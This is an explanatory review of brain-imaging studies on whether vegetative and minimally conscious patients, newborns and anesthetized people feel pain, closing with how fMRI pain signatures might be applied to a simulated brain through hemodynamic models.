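A patient who doesn't react may still be in pain. All five minimally conscious patients studied by Boly and colleagues had stiff, spastic muscles and weakness or paralysis on both sides of the body. Calabrò and colleagues report that some people who later recovered awareness have described vivid memories of pain.

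### What the scans found

The earliest of the main studies used positron emission tomography (PET), which can map blood flow in the brain by tracking slightly radioactive water. In *Cortical processing of noxious somatosensory stimuli in the persistent vegetative state*, Laureys, Faymonville and colleagues (2002) scanned 15 vegetative patients and 15 healthy people at rest and during strong electrical stimulation of a nerve at the wrist. The healthy people found the stimulation highly unpleasant or painful.

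The patients' brains used only 40 percent as much energy as normal, but the shocks still activated the midbrain, the thalamus and the primary somatosensory cortex in every patient. They did not activate the secondary somatosensory cortex, the insula or the anterior cingulate in any patient. Laureys and colleagues also tested functional connectivity, meaning whether activity in different regions rises and falls together. The patients' primary somatosensory cortex was functionally disconnected from the regions that would normally process its signals further. The researchers concluded that the response was isolated.

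Kassubek and colleagues found wider activity in seven vegetative patients. Painful electrical stimulation activated both somatosensory areas, the posterior insula and the cingulate cortex. The patients' heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure also rose markedly. But the researchers applied a statistical correction for only a small, preselected part of the brain, which makes it easier for a weak response to count as significant.

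Boly and colleagues used the same setup as the 2002 study to scan five minimally conscious patients, and compared them with the original 15 vegetative patients and 15 healthy people. In the minimally conscious patients, the shocks activated the thalamus, both somatosensory areas, the insular region, the anterior cingulate, and parts of the frontal and parietal cortex. All the cortical regions of the pain matrix responded more strongly than in the vegetative patients. Weaker shocks can't explain the vegetative patients' smaller response, because they received 14.2 milliamperes on average, compared with 8.6 for the minimally conscious patients. Connectivity between the primary somatosensory cortex and the frontal and parietal regions was largely normal in the minimally conscious group.

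The researchers found no region that responded significantly less in the minimally conscious patients than in healthy people. But with only five patients, they could easily have missed a real difference, as they acknowledge. After allowing for the size of the groups, the activity covered 1,471 voxels in the patients and 4,395 in the healthy people. The researchers looked for activity in the patients only where healthy people had shown it, so they would have missed any pain processing elsewhere in the patients' brains.

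Markl and colleagues used fMRI, which allowed them to analyze each patient separately. They gave 30 vegetative patients and 15 healthy people three rounds of shocks to the left index finger, each with one shock per second for a minute and then a minute of rest. Fourteen patients showed no response in any of the regions tested. Fifteen responded in what the researchers call the sensory part of the pain network, and nine in the affective part (the anterior cingulate and the anterior insula). Eight patients responded in both.

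The figure of 15 overstates how many patients had a normal sensory response to pain. The researchers counted the cerebellum as part of the sensory network, though it is best known for coordinating movement. In eight of the 15 patients, the cerebellum was the only region in that network that responded. The other seven had activity in the thalamus, the somatosensory cortex or the posterior insula.

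The figure of nine is also hard to interpret, because only nine of the 15 healthy people showed a response in the affective regions, though all of them rated the shocks as painful. The two who reported the most pain, at 7 and 6 out of 10, were among those who showed no such response. So a patient could probably be in considerable pain without showing it either.

Suppose the method detects pain in patients as often as it did in healthy people, 60 percent of the time, and never responds to anything else. Nine responses would then suggest that about 15 of the 30 patients were in pain. But if the affective regions also respond when nothing hurts, the true number could be much lower, or even zero. We can't tell which is right because the study compared the shocks only with rest.

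Markl and colleagues also found that patients who moved more in response to a painful stimulus at the bedside tended to have fewer active brain regions (a correlation of −0.60). Seven of the ten patients who pulled away showed no brain response, while the two who didn't react at all had the most widespread responses. This may be because patients who withdrew also moved in the scanner, which blurred their scans. Judging by movement would often have given a doctor a different answer than judging by the scan about which patients might be in pain.

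### Why do the studies disagree?

The three studies of vegetative patients differ in several ways that could affect the results.

| Study | Vegetative patients | Cause of injury | Time since injury | Response in the secondary somatosensory cortex, insula or cingulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laureys and colleagues | 15 | Mixed, including 3 with trauma | About 5 weeks from admission | None in any patient |
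| Kassubek and colleagues | 7 | Lack of oxygen | 3 months to 4 years | In the group as a whole |
| Markl and colleagues | 30 | Mostly lack of oxygen, none with trauma | 1 month to 24 years | In 11 patients |

The cause of injury probably doesn't explain much of the difference between Kassubek's results and Laureys's. Kassubek's patients had been injured by a lack of oxygen, yet they showed more activity than Laureys's. We might have expected less, because an expert task force considered the vegetative state permanent after three months if a lack of oxygen had caused it, but only after a year if the cause was trauma (Graham, 2018, *Can they Feel?*). At least eight of Laureys's 15 patients had also lost oxygen, through cardiac arrest, breathing failure or carbon monoxide poisoning.

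The time since injury could matter more, but the evidence is inconsistent. Kassubek's patients were scanned much later after injury than Laureys's, which would fit a slow recovery of the pain network. In the fMRI study, however, all four patients who had been vegetative for less than three months showed sensory responses, compared with 11 of the other 26. That difference is only just statistically significant, but it suggests that responses are more common sooner after injury.

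Misdiagnosis could explain some of the wider responses. Jain and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies*, describe three studies that reexamined patients diagnosed as vegetative and found signs of awareness in 17 of 44, 18 of 44 and 16 of 40. Two of the studies used the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which detects signs that a less systematic examination misses.

But Markl and colleagues had used this scale on 26 of their 30 patients, usually several times. They couldn't use it on the other four, who had come a long way and went straight to the scanner. None of those four showed the responses, though we would expect to see them especially in those patients if careless diagnosis were the explanation.

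Even a careful bedside examination can miss a patient who is aware but can't move. Researchers have asked vegetative patients to imagine playing tennis or walking through their homes, and looked for the matching brain activity. Graham reports that 17 to 19 percent of patients produced it on request. If the same share applied to Markl's 30 patients, five or six would have been aware. Hidden awareness could account for many of the nine affective responses, but Markl's team didn't ask patients to imagine anything, so we don't know whether the patients who showed those responses could also have done the imagery task.

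Differences in method are at least as likely an explanation. All the patients in the 2002 PET study showed activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, but only three of Markl's 30 did. If Markl's patients had been more aware, they should have shown at least as much activity at this early stage of processing. In the PET study, the researchers increased the current for each person until the brain's electrical response was as large as possible. Markl and colleagues used the same moderate current for everyone, and they suspect that a stronger one would have produced more activity. Four of their 15 healthy participants also showed no response in this area.

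The claim about "every" patient in the PET study may also be too strong. Boly and colleagues later wrote that this kind of PET can't reliably map activity in individual patients, and that their group results don't rule out widespread responses in some vegetative patients.

### Painful and painless stimuli

All four scanning studies compared painful stimulation with rest, so the salience objection applies to each. The patients' brains may have responded to a sudden, strong stimulus rather than to pain.

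De Tommaso, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *Cortical responses to salient nociceptive and not nociceptive stimuli*, used EEG to make the missing comparison between painful and painless stimuli. They studied five vegetative patients, four minimally conscious patients (one of whom was emerging from that state) and 11 healthy people. They gave everyone painful laser pulses, painless electrical pulses, tones and flashes of a checkerboard in random order, 10 to 12 seconds apart, following the method of Mouraux and Iannetti. All four stimuli produced a similar large wave in healthy people. The table shows how many patients had a reliable response to each.

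| Stimulus | Vegetative (5) | Minimally conscious (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Painful laser | 5 | 4 |
| Tone | 3 | 2 |
| Checkerboard | 3 | 2 |
| Painless electrical pulse | 0 | 2 |

The laser was the only stimulus that produced a response in all nine patients. De Tommaso and colleagues suggest that a badly damaged brain reserves its remaining capacity for stimuli that may be dangerous, which would mean that pain has a special status after all. But the researchers didn't match the stimuli for salience. Healthy people rated the laser's pain at 5 to 7 out of 10, while the electrical pulse caused only a clear mechanical sensation. If an injury raises the strength a stimulus needs to produce a response, the strongest stimulus would be the last to stop producing one, whether or not it hurt.

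The response to the laser is also weak evidence about consciousness. Its size was normal in four of the five vegetative patients and did not correlate significantly with patients' scores on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. The only difference was that it came later in less responsive patients. So either all nine patients felt pain, or the response can occur without it. Salomons and colleagues' study of people born unable to feel pain suggests that the second is at least possible.

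Responses to the *painless* stimuli separated the groups better. A statistical model based on them correctly classified 18 of the 20 participants as vegetative, minimally conscious or healthy, but 11 of those 18 were healthy, and only two of the four minimally conscious patients were classified correctly. When the researchers tested the model on people whose data had not been used to build it, it correctly classified only one of those four patients. This is weak evidence for a diagnostic test, though it fits the idea that patients respond to more kinds of stimuli as they recover.

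Vegetative patients' pain networks can also respond to the sound of someone else in pain. Pistoia and colleagues describe an fMRI study by Yu and colleagues in which 44 vegetative patients heard other people's cries of pain. The cries activated the affective regions in 30 percent of the patients, compared with neutral voices. Markl and colleagues found the same percentage with electric shocks. The same patients might not respond to both, but a response in these regions is not enough to show that a patient is in pain.

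Gamma oscillations, fast brain rhythms that may be more specific to pain, could be more informative. Pistoia and colleagues cite an EEG study by Naro and colleagues in which repeated laser pulses increased these oscillations in all 15 minimally conscious patients but only five of 18 vegetative patients. If the increase is specific to pain in patients too, those five vegetative patients would be good candidates for further tests. Researchers would have to check that it is specific by comparing the laser with an equally salient touch in the same patients.

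### Do minimally conscious patients feel pain?

Boly and colleagues argue that the near-normal activity and connectivity in their five patients probably reflect conscious perception of the painful stimulus. They rely on research suggesting that people become conscious of a stimulus when sensory areas are active together with frontal and parietal areas. They also interpret activity in the anterior cingulate as a sign that pain may bother these patients.

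The evidence for consciousness is more convincing than the evidence for pain. In an earlier review, Boly, Faymonville and colleagues (2005) reported that minimally conscious patients also respond much as healthy people do to sounds and emotional stimuli. Their brains seem to process many kinds of input more fully than those of vegetative patients. This suggests that minimally conscious patients are aware of what is happening to them, which their behavior already gave us reason to believe.

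The scans help to rule out the possibility that the injury has cut off pain signals in a patient who is otherwise aware, because signals from the wrist reach the cortex and spread much as they do in healthy people. The strongest response was around the secondary somatosensory cortex and posterior insula, close to the part of the parietal operculum that Horing and colleagues found to respond preferentially to pain. This location doesn't establish that the response reflects pain, because the area also responds to touch.

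It is therefore reasonable to infer that minimally conscious patients can feel pain, but the inference rests mostly on their diagnosis. They are at least partly aware, their pathways seem to work, and aware people with working pathways usually feel pain. The evidence that they mind it is more indirect. Activity in the cingulate accompanies surprise and attention as well as unpleasantness, and Roger, who had no anterior cingulate, still suffered from cold water. We have to assume that these patients dislike pain, and our reason is the same one we have for assuming that most people do.

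Brain scans don't settle whether vegetative patients feel pain. A widespread response to a painful stimulus may justify further tests for awareness, such as the imagery tests. The lack of one is only weak evidence that a patient feels no pain, because healthy people in pain sometimes don't show one either. Pistoia and colleagues add that experimenters must keep their stimuli mild for ethical reasons, so a patient who shows no response to a shock in the scanner might still feel stronger pain, such as that of a kidney stone.

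The NPS would not easily solve these problems. Markl's patients had lost a lot of brain tissue, averaging 3.1 on a scale where 4 means very severe shrinkage. A low NPS score might therefore reflect only the missing tissue, as it might in Roger. Researchers could partly avoid this with a forced-choice test, which compares the same patient's scores for a painful stimulus and an equally salient touch. A higher score for the painful stimulus would show that the brain still distinguishes the two, but not that the patient is aware of the difference.

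### The case for treating them anyway

These patients have many possible sources of pain. Zasler, Formisano and Aloisi (2022), in *Pain in Persons with Disorders of Consciousness*, list fractures, catheters and feeding tubes in the early weeks, and later muscle spasms, stiffened joints and damaged skin. Even the exercises therapists use to keep joints moving may hurt. In the EEG study, four of the nine patients had pressure ulcers.

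Doctors don't have to be sure that a patient feels pain before treating it. Suppose untreated pain would be ten times as bad for the patient as a painkiller's side effects. The drug is then worth giving whenever the chance of pain is above 10 percent. Suppose also that the chance is 30 percent before a scan, and that the scan detects 60 percent of patients in pain and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. A negative result would lower the chance of pain only to 16 percent, so the drug would still be worth giving and the scan would not have changed the decision.

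Boly and colleagues recommend painkillers for minimally conscious patients, especially during surgery and other invasive procedures. They also say the evidence doesn't justify leaving potentially painful conditions untreated in vegetative patients. Painkillers may help even patients who feel nothing, by preventing a harmful surge of stress hormones. Graham argues that patients with hidden awareness should be treated as if they can feel pain, even without conclusive evidence.

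The argument is weaker for strong drugs given over a long time. Pistoia and colleagues favor painkillers "just in case", but warn that too much medication can be toxic and that sedation can hide signs of returning consciousness. If the side effects were half as bad as the pain, the chance of pain would have to be above 50 percent to justify treatment. But Zasler and colleagues note that relieving pain may help a patient take part in examinations and therapy. A doctor might therefore give a painkiller before a painful procedure almost automatically, but need better evidence before prescribing months of opioids.

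### Can a scan validate a bedside pain scale?

Doctors can't scan a patient every time they need to assess pain, so researchers developed a bedside scale, the *Nociception Coma Scale-Revised* (NCS-R). An examiner presses on the patient's fingernail and rates the movement, sounds and facial expression that follow from 0 to 3 each. Researchers have proposed a total of 4 as the threshold for possible pain. One vegetative patient in the EEG study pulled the hand away (2), made no sound (0) and grimaced (2), for a total of 4. A minimally conscious patient reached for the painful place (3), groaned (1) and cried (3), for a total of 7.

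De Tommaso and colleagues describe how researchers developed the scale by comparing 64 patients' reactions to pressure on the nail, a tap on the shoulder, and no stimulus. Movement, sounds and facial expressions scored higher after nail pressure than after the tap, but visual reactions did not, so the researchers removed them from the revised version. This test had a painless comparison, which the scanning studies lacked. But a tap on the shoulder is much easier to ignore than hard pressure on a nail, so the difference could reflect the strength of the stimulus rather than pain.

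The scale can also miss pain in patients who can't move or speak. Zasler and colleagues report that it is hard to use with people who have breathing tubes, paralysis or language problems. In a preliminary study, movements chosen for each patient, such as opening a clenched hand, produced more reactions than pressing on the nail. So a low score may only mean that the examiner used the wrong stimulus.

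Chatelle and colleagues compared NCS-R scores with brain metabolism, using PET scans that measure how much glucose brain tissue consumes. According to de Tommaso and colleagues, patients with higher scores had higher metabolism in the rear part of the anterior cingulate. Researchers have taken this as support for the scale because many link the anterior cingulate to the unpleasantness of pain.

This support is weak because the cingulate is only loosely linked to pain. A patient with a less damaged brain is likely to have a more active cingulate and to be more able to move, groan and grimace, so the two measures could correlate even if neither tracked pain. Zasler and colleagues cite a study in which scores on the scale rose with patients' level of consciousness, as this explanation would predict.

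Even if cingulate activity did correlate with pain, a scale that correlated with cingulate activity might not. If *r<sub>sc</sub>* is the correlation between the scale and cingulate activity, and *r<sub>cp</sub>* the correlation between cingulate activity and pain, the correlation between the scale and pain can be as low as:

$$r_{sc}\,r_{cp} - \sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{cp}^2)}$$

A correlation of 0.7 would be impressive in this field. But even if the scale correlated with the scan at 0.7, and the scan with pain at 0.7, the correlation between the scale and pain could be as low as −0.02, which is essentially zero. This could happen if the scale followed the part of the cingulate's activity that reflects attention rather than the part that reflects pain.

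The EEG study gives some reason to doubt that the NCS-R measures pain. Among its nine patients, those with higher NCS-R scores had larger brain responses to a tone (a correlation of 0.62), but not to the painful laser. This is the opposite of what we would hope for from a pain scale, though the sample is very small.

A better check would use patients' own reports. Graham describes patients who seemed vegetative but correctly answered yes-or-no questions about their lives by imagining different activities in a scanner. Researchers could ask such patients whether a stimulus hurt and compare the answers with the scale and the scan. Boly and colleagues caution that a patient who answers simple questions better than chance may not reliably answer "Are you in pain?" Researchers would therefore need to ask repeatedly and include stimuli that shouldn't hurt.

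## Do pain signatures carry over to infants and to people under anesthesia?

Newborn babies can't tell anyone whether something hurts. In the 1980s, doctors routinely gave them drugs that stopped them from moving during surgery but not adequate pain relief, as Goksan, Hartley and colleagues (2015) recount in *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*. They also cite a review which found that babies in intensive care had an average of 11 painful procedures a day and that 60 percent received no painkillers.

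A brain signature of pain could help these babies if it worked on them. Experiments on infants and on people under anesthesia are the closest researchers have come to testing a pain marker on brains unlike those used to develop it.

### Newborns and pinpricks

Goksan and colleagues scanned ten adults and ten healthy newborns with an average age of three days. They pressed a pinprick device against the left foot without breaking the skin. The infants received a force of at most 128 millinewtons, about the weight of 13 grams, and the adults received up to four times that.

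Of the 20 brain regions that responded in the adults, 18 also responded in the infants. The exceptions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps people judge how good or bad something is. At 128 millinewtons, 14 percent of the infants' voxels were active, compared with less than 1 percent of the adults'. The researchers concluded that an infant's experience of pain is probably similar to an adult's.

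The overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds. Goksan and colleagues counted a region as active if more than one of its voxels passed the statistical threshold, and they treated large structures such as the visual cortex as single regions. Two brains can easily match by this standard. The study also lacked a painless stimulus for comparison, so the salience objection applies here too. Eleven regions responded more strongly to greater force in the adults, but none did so reliably in the infants, who received only three levels of force and drifted in and out of sleep.

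The researchers took activity in the anterior cingulate as a sign that infants can feel the emotional side of pain, and the lack of activity in the amygdala as a sign that they may not feel all of it. Neither inference is reliable, because the cingulate also responds to harmless tones and the amygdala often doesn't respond in frightened adults.

Goksan and colleagues accept that such inferences are speculative but argue that they get stronger the more closely an infant's brain activity matches an adult's. This is true only if the matching features distinguish pain from other states. The infants also pulled their legs away at every level of force, but a reflex could explain that. Ranger and Grunau (2015), in *How do babies feel pain?*, ask whether reflexes could also explain crying and a faster heart rate during medical procedures.

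### Fitting adult weights to an infant's brain

In *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* (2020), Duff, Moultrie and colleagues, including Wager, applied the adult signatures themselves, among them the NPS and SIIPS1. They used two groups of newborns, scanned on different machines, and ten adults, apparently the same ones as in the earlier study.

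The researchers warped a template of the newborn brain to fit the standard adult template, so that each of the signature's weights fell on roughly the corresponding part of the infant's brain. They estimated the infants' activity using a response curve measured in newborns, because blood flow responds somewhat differently at that age. They compared each infant's map with the signature by cosine similarity.

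The table shows the results for the two forces that everyone received, 64 and 128 millinewtons.

| | Adults (10) | Infants, group A (15) | Infants, group B (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the NPS | 0.012 to 0.024 | 0.009 to 0.018 | 0.008 to 0.017 |
| NPS regions with positive weights | Match | Match | Match |
| NPS regions with negative weights | Weak match | Reversed at the higher force | Reversed at the higher force |
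| SIIPS1 | Match | No match | No match |

At the higher force, the NPS response was statistically significant in both groups of infants, though only just in group A (*p* = 0.048). The scores were very low in both adults and infants, below even the average for stomach stretching in Van Oudenhove's data, but the pinpricks were mild. The adults rated the higher force between 0.1 and 2.9 out of 10, and these forces don't visibly distress infants.

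Duff and colleagues conclude that newborns encode the intensity of a harmful stimulus much as adults do, but the evidence for this is thin. The stronger force produced higher scores in both groups, though the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the groups and used only the regions with positive weights. They also suggest that newborns lack the influences of expectation and motivation on pain, which SIIPS1 is supposed to detect. This is plausible, since a three-day-old doesn't know what a pinprick is.

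The results could also be explained by a pinprick raising activity almost everywhere in an infant's brain. Regions with positive weights would then match the signature, and regions with negative weights would change in the opposite direction from it, as Duff and colleagues found. In the invented signature from earlier, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, a rise of 1 in every voxel gives a score of 0.6, even though the activity doesn't follow the signature's pattern.

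The researchers could have tested this with a signature they had for the brain's global signal. They also had signatures for rejection, negative emotion and other people's pain. None of these responded in the adults, so the researchers didn't apply them to the infants. This was a reasonable way to compare the two groups, but it left out the controls that would have told us most about the infants. A completely uniform rise is unlikely, because Goksan and colleagues found no response in some regions, such as the olfactory cortex, but a broad, uneven rise could have much the same effect.

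Duff and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the reversal, including immature inhibition and differences in blood flow. Their newborn response curve came from the somatosensory cortex, so it may not fit other brain regions. They think attention or stress is a less likely explanation for the NPS response because the NPS was designed to be specific to pain. But breathlessness and finger tapping also raise the score in adults, and the NPS could be even less specific in infants. They agree that its specificity in infants needs more testing.

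### Without a rating to check against

In the adults, NPS scores correlated with pain ratings at 0.61. The infants' scores can't be checked against pain ratings, so a score that rises with force might reflect the damage signals, the pain or the baby's alertness.

An infant's behavior is a poor substitute for a self-reported pain rating. Duff and colleagues note that some infants score high on behavioral pain scales during a diaper change. Goksan and colleagues cite a trial in which a sugar solution lowered newborns' scores on a clinical pain scale without reducing their brains' response to a harmful stimulus. The sugar may have relieved the pain through processes the brain measure missed, or it may only have calmed the babies, who couldn't report what they felt as adults could.

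Duff and colleagues suggest applying the signatures to children aged six and over, who can rate their own pain. If the signatures worked in six-year-olds, we would have somewhat more reason to trust them in newborns, but the brain changes a great deal in six years. The researchers also hope to use the NPS to test painkillers in infants. A drug that lowered the score would probably be reducing the processing of damage signals, which is useful to know even if the score doesn't measure pain.

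### Brain responses under anesthesia

Researchers can ask a person to rate a stimulus before anesthesia, then apply it again during anesthesia, when the person presumably feels nothing. Most general anesthetics remove consciousness without relieving pain, according to *Preventing pediatric chronic postsurgical pain*, so damage signals can still reach the brain. If a marker keeps responding to these signals, it tracks nociception rather than felt pain.

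Some responses to harmful stimuli persist under anesthesia. Lichtner, Auksztulewicz and colleagues gave volunteers increasing doses of propofol, a common anesthetic (*Effects of propofol anesthesia on the processing of noxious stimuli*). Low to medium doses abolished the responses to harmless and moderately harmful stimuli. But intense harmful stimuli still activated the spinal cord and the brain during anesthesia so deep that the EEG was flat between bursts of activity. As the dose rose, the response to these stimuli disappeared from the insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex, while the response in the frontal cortex grew much larger.

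The choice of marker therefore matters, because a doctor who looked for any response to a harmful stimulus would find one even in deeply unconscious people. Looking only at the insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex would do better, at least at high doses. In a dissertation on this research, Lichtner (2019) adds that the usual clinical signs, such as changes in blood pressure, disappeared at much lighter levels of anesthesia than the brain response did.

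*Effects of remifentanil on brain responses to noxious stimuli* (Pujol, Martínez-Vilavella and colleagues, 2023) studied 26 volunteers who were unconscious on propofol. The researchers pressed on each volunteer's thumbnail with a pressure the volunteer had rated 6 or 7 out of 10 while awake. They also gave the volunteers the opioid remifentanil at three doses.

At the lowest dose, the pressure still activated the primary somatosensory cortex and the anterior cingulate. At the middle dose, most of the response was in regions sensitive to arousal, such as the brainstem, thalamus and visual cortex. At the highest dose, the researchers found no significant response.

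These people seemed to be unconscious, so their cingulate response casts some doubt on treating activity there as a sign that pain feels bad. But they were only lightly unconscious, and some may have felt something. They no longer responded to speech, though a fairly strong stimulus could have woken them, and the researchers had no reliable EEG to confirm how deeply they were sedated. The study also had no scans of the same people awake or on propofol alone, so we can't tell how much each drug changed the response.

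Pujol and colleagues criticize a related experiment by Lichtner's group for stimulating a nerve directly with electricity, which also activates fibers that carry harmless touch, so some of the activity may not have been nociceptive. But surgery produces similar results. *fNIRS brain measures of ongoing nociception during surgical incisions under anesthesia* used light to measure blood oxygen in patients' brains and found a signal that followed the surgeon's incisions and shrank when patients received opioids. The researchers are confident that the signal reflects nociception but are more cautious about calling it pain.

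In *EEG responses to standardised noxious stimulation during clinical anaesthesia*, another marker, the brain wave that normally follows a painful electric shock, did disappear once patients received propofol. Propofol has no lasting effect on pain ratings, so pain relief probably doesn't explain the loss. But similar waves follow loud tones in people who are awake, and the waves shrink when a painful pulse is repeated, even though it hurts just as much. The wave may therefore depend on consciousness but still be a poor measure of pain.

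The brain's response to harmful stimuli under anesthesia depends on the drug as well as on the loss of consciousness. *Preventing pediatric chronic postsurgical pain* cites an fMRI study of macaques in which harmful stimuli activated the insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex under propofol or pentobarbital, but not under isoflurane. If the monkeys were unconscious on all three drugs, the difference in brain activity can't be due to what they felt.

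The macaque study compared brain regions rather than applying a signature. To score a macaque's scan with the NPS, researchers would have to decide which part of the monkey's cortex corresponds to each human voxel. That is harder than fitting a newborn's brain to an adult's, and a macaque, like a newborn, can't rate its pain.

### Information that fades with sedation

A marker of felt pain might work better if it measured how widely information about a stimulus spreads through the brain. In *Widespread, perception-related information in the human brain scales with levels of consciousness* (2024), Vigotsky, Jabakhanji and colleagues tested where this information is, using scans from earlier studies, including Liang and colleagues' comparison of pain with equally intense touch.

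For each pair of stimuli, the researchers measured how consistently each voxel in the cortex responded more to one than to the other. They sorted the voxels into ten equal groups, from most to least consistent, and used each group as a separate signature. Even the least consistent group could correctly rank a pair of maps, one of each kind, from people it had not been trained on more than 70 percent of the time on average. About 10,000 of these voxels together contained useful information, even though an ordinary analysis would have treated them as noise.

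The researchers then analyzed scans of 17 people who had listened to a five-minute story while awake, lightly sedated with propofol, deeply sedated, and recovering. They tested how well activity in each region distinguished listening from rest. Activity in the auditory cortex did so equally well at every level of sedation. Activity in other regions, including the visual and motor cortex, did worse as sedation deepened and improved again during recovery.

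We would want a marker of experience to give this kind of result, because sensory cortex still responds to the stimulus while the widespread information changes with consciousness. Vigotsky and colleagues argue that at least some of this information is necessary for conscious perception. Their data support only the weaker claim that activity in the auditory cortex isn't sufficient for it. The rest of the brain may contribute something other than this information, and some of the information may come from following the plot, which a sedated listener can't do.

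The sedation data also came from sounds rather than painful stimuli. Pain may behave differently, since the frontal cortex responded more strongly to intense harmful stimuli as Lichtner's volunteers received more propofol. This doesn't contradict Vigotsky's result, because a region can become more active while its activity carries less information about the stimulus. To find out whether pain does behave differently, researchers would need to repeat the analysis with painful heat and equally intense touch at each level of sedation.

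### A two-sided test

Based on these experiments, researchers could test any marker they want to use in a new population by checking that it responds when they have independent reasons to think someone is in pain, and stops responding when they know the person feels nothing. Both checks are needed because a marker that always responded, or never did, would still pass one of them.

The table compares two hypothetical markers, applied to the same painful stimulus. The last column gives the probability of pain when the marker responds, assuming a 50 percent probability beforehand.

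| Marker | Responds in people awake and in pain | Responds in people under anesthesia | Probability of pain after a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| B | 60% | 5% | 92% |

Marker A detects more of the people in pain, but its response is almost useless for judging whether someone feels pain. A researcher who tested only awake people would wrongly choose Marker A.

A marker can also stop responding for reasons unrelated to experience. An injection that numbs the hand keeps damage signals from reaching the brain, so even a marker that measured only nociception would stop responding. High doses of remifentanil do the same, so the lack of a response at Pujol's highest dose is weak evidence that the marker tracks experience. Propofol without an opioid is a better test, because many of the signals still reach the brain. Researchers should also check that the scanner can still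 detect activity in the sedated brain, as it could in the auditory cortex of Vigotsky's listeners.

Researchers could run this test on the NPS in adults by applying painful heat to the same people while awake and under several different anesthetics, then comparing their NPS scores. Lichtner and colleagues have publicly shared data from their propofol study, which may allow a first attempt without anesthetizing anyone else.

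Passing the test in adults would show that the signature depends on consciousness in an adult brain, but not that the same pattern means pain in a newborn, in a patient who has lost part of the cortex, or in a simulated brain. Researchers could run half of the test on newborns during operations that are necessary anyway, using EEG or light sensors instead of a scanner, but they would still have no independent confirmation that any of the babies felt pain. At best, they could start with children who can rate their pain and move to younger ones, checking at each age whether the signature still agrees with the ratings, until they reach children too young to give a rating.

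## How could a classifier trained on brain scans read a simulated brain?

The Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) applies its weights to the BOLD signal, which fMRI measures from changes in blood oxygen. A simulated brain consists of numbers that describe the state of its neurons and synapses, so the NPS can't use those numbers directly.

Researchers could calculate the scan that the simulated neurons would have produced in a real head, then apply the existing signatures to it. They could also train a new classifier on the simulated neurons, or silence particular neurons and see how the model's behavior changes.

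### From neurons to blood

To simulate a scan, researchers use a *hemodynamic forward model*, a set of equations that calculates the BOLD signal from neural activity. The most common is the balloon model, which Stephan, Weiskopf and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing hemodynamic models with DCM*, give in full:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = x - \kappa s - \gamma (f - 1) \qquad\qquad \frac{df}{dt} = s$$

$$\tau \frac{dv}{dt} = f - v^{1/\alpha} \qquad\qquad \tau \frac{dq}{dt} = f\,\frac{1-(1-E_0)^{1/f}}{E_0} - v^{1/\alpha}\,\frac{q}{v}$$

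$$\text{BOLD change} = V_0\left[k_1(1-q) + k_2\left(1-\frac{q}{v}\right) + k_3(1-v)\right]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | Neural activity in the voxel |
| *s* | Signal that makes blood vessels widen |
| *f* | Blood flow, relative to rest |
| *v* | Volume of blood in the small veins, relative to rest |
| *q* | Amount of deoxyhemoglobin (hemoglobin that has given up its oxygen), relative to rest |
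| κ, γ | How fast *s* fades, and how strongly extra flow suppresses it |
| τ | Average time blood takes to pass through the veins |
| α | Stiffness of the veins |
| *E*<sub>0</sub> | Share of the blood's oxygen that the tissue takes at rest |
| *V*<sub>0</sub> | Share of the voxel that venous blood fills at rest |
| *k*<sub>1</sub>, *k*<sub>2</sub>, *k*<sub>3</sub> | Constants that depend on the scanner and the blood |

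Neural activity raises *s*, which increases blood flow. The extra flow then suppresses *s*, so the response levels off. According to *A tutorial on group effective connectivity analysis, part 1* (2019), the veins inflate like a balloon and expel deoxygenated blood faster, so *q* falls. In the last equation, a lower *q* produces a higher BOLD signal.

Suppose neural activity holds blood flow at 50 percent above rest. With the constants in *Adolescent maturation of cortical excitation-inhibition ratio based on individualized biophysical network modeling*, blood volume settles 14 percent above rest, deoxyhemoglobin 19 percent below, and the BOLD signal 1.6 percent above. Doubling the neural activity would double the extra flow but bring the signal to only 2.5 percent above rest. *Robust and Sparse Group Dynamic Causal Modeling via Student-t Parametric Empirical Bayes* (2026), which still uses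 the same equations, notes more generally that changes in neural coupling don't translate linearly or instantly into changes in BOLD.

### What the equations assume

A simulation gives researchers every spike (an impulse that a neuron sends on) and every synaptic current, so they have to choose which to enter as *x*. The BOLD signal follows neurons' inputs more closely than their spikes, though the difference was slight in the monkeys that Nikos Logothetis and colleagues studied with electrodes and fMRI in 2001.

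This favors synaptic currents, and *Embedding Task-Based Neural Models into a Connectome-Based Model of the Cerebral Cortex* uses synaptic activity. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, use the spike rate instead. The choice matters when a region receives strong inhibition, because its synapses are then active while its neurons fire little. BOLD there would fall in a model driven by spikes but could rise in one driven by all synaptic activity.

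Jafarian, Litvak and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing dynamic causal models of neurovascular coupling with fMRI and EEG/MEG*, still list the neural source of the fMRI signal in humans as an open question. They offer a way to compare possible answers and demonstrate it on one person.

Real vessels also differ between regions. Stephan and colleagues compared eight versions of the last equation using scans of 12 people. The best version estimated, separately for each region, the ratio of signal from inside the blood vessels to signal from the tissue around them. Earlier estimates of this ratio ranged from 0.4 to 1.43. A simulated brain has no vessels to measure, so its builders have to take such constants from other studies, and the values can vary a lot. With Jafarian and colleagues' constants, the 50 percent rise in flow raises the BOLD signal by 4.8 percent instead of 1.6 percent, mainly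 because they assume that venous blood fills 8 percent of the tissue rather than 2 percent.

If every voxel were wrong by the same factor, researchers could correct for it by changing the threshold. An error in one region is worse because it changes the pattern. In the invented three-voxel signature from earlier, the painful map scored 1.55, above the threshold of 1.0. If the forward model gave voxel A half its real vascular response, the score would drop to 0.95, and the test would miss the pain even though the neurons' activity had not changed.

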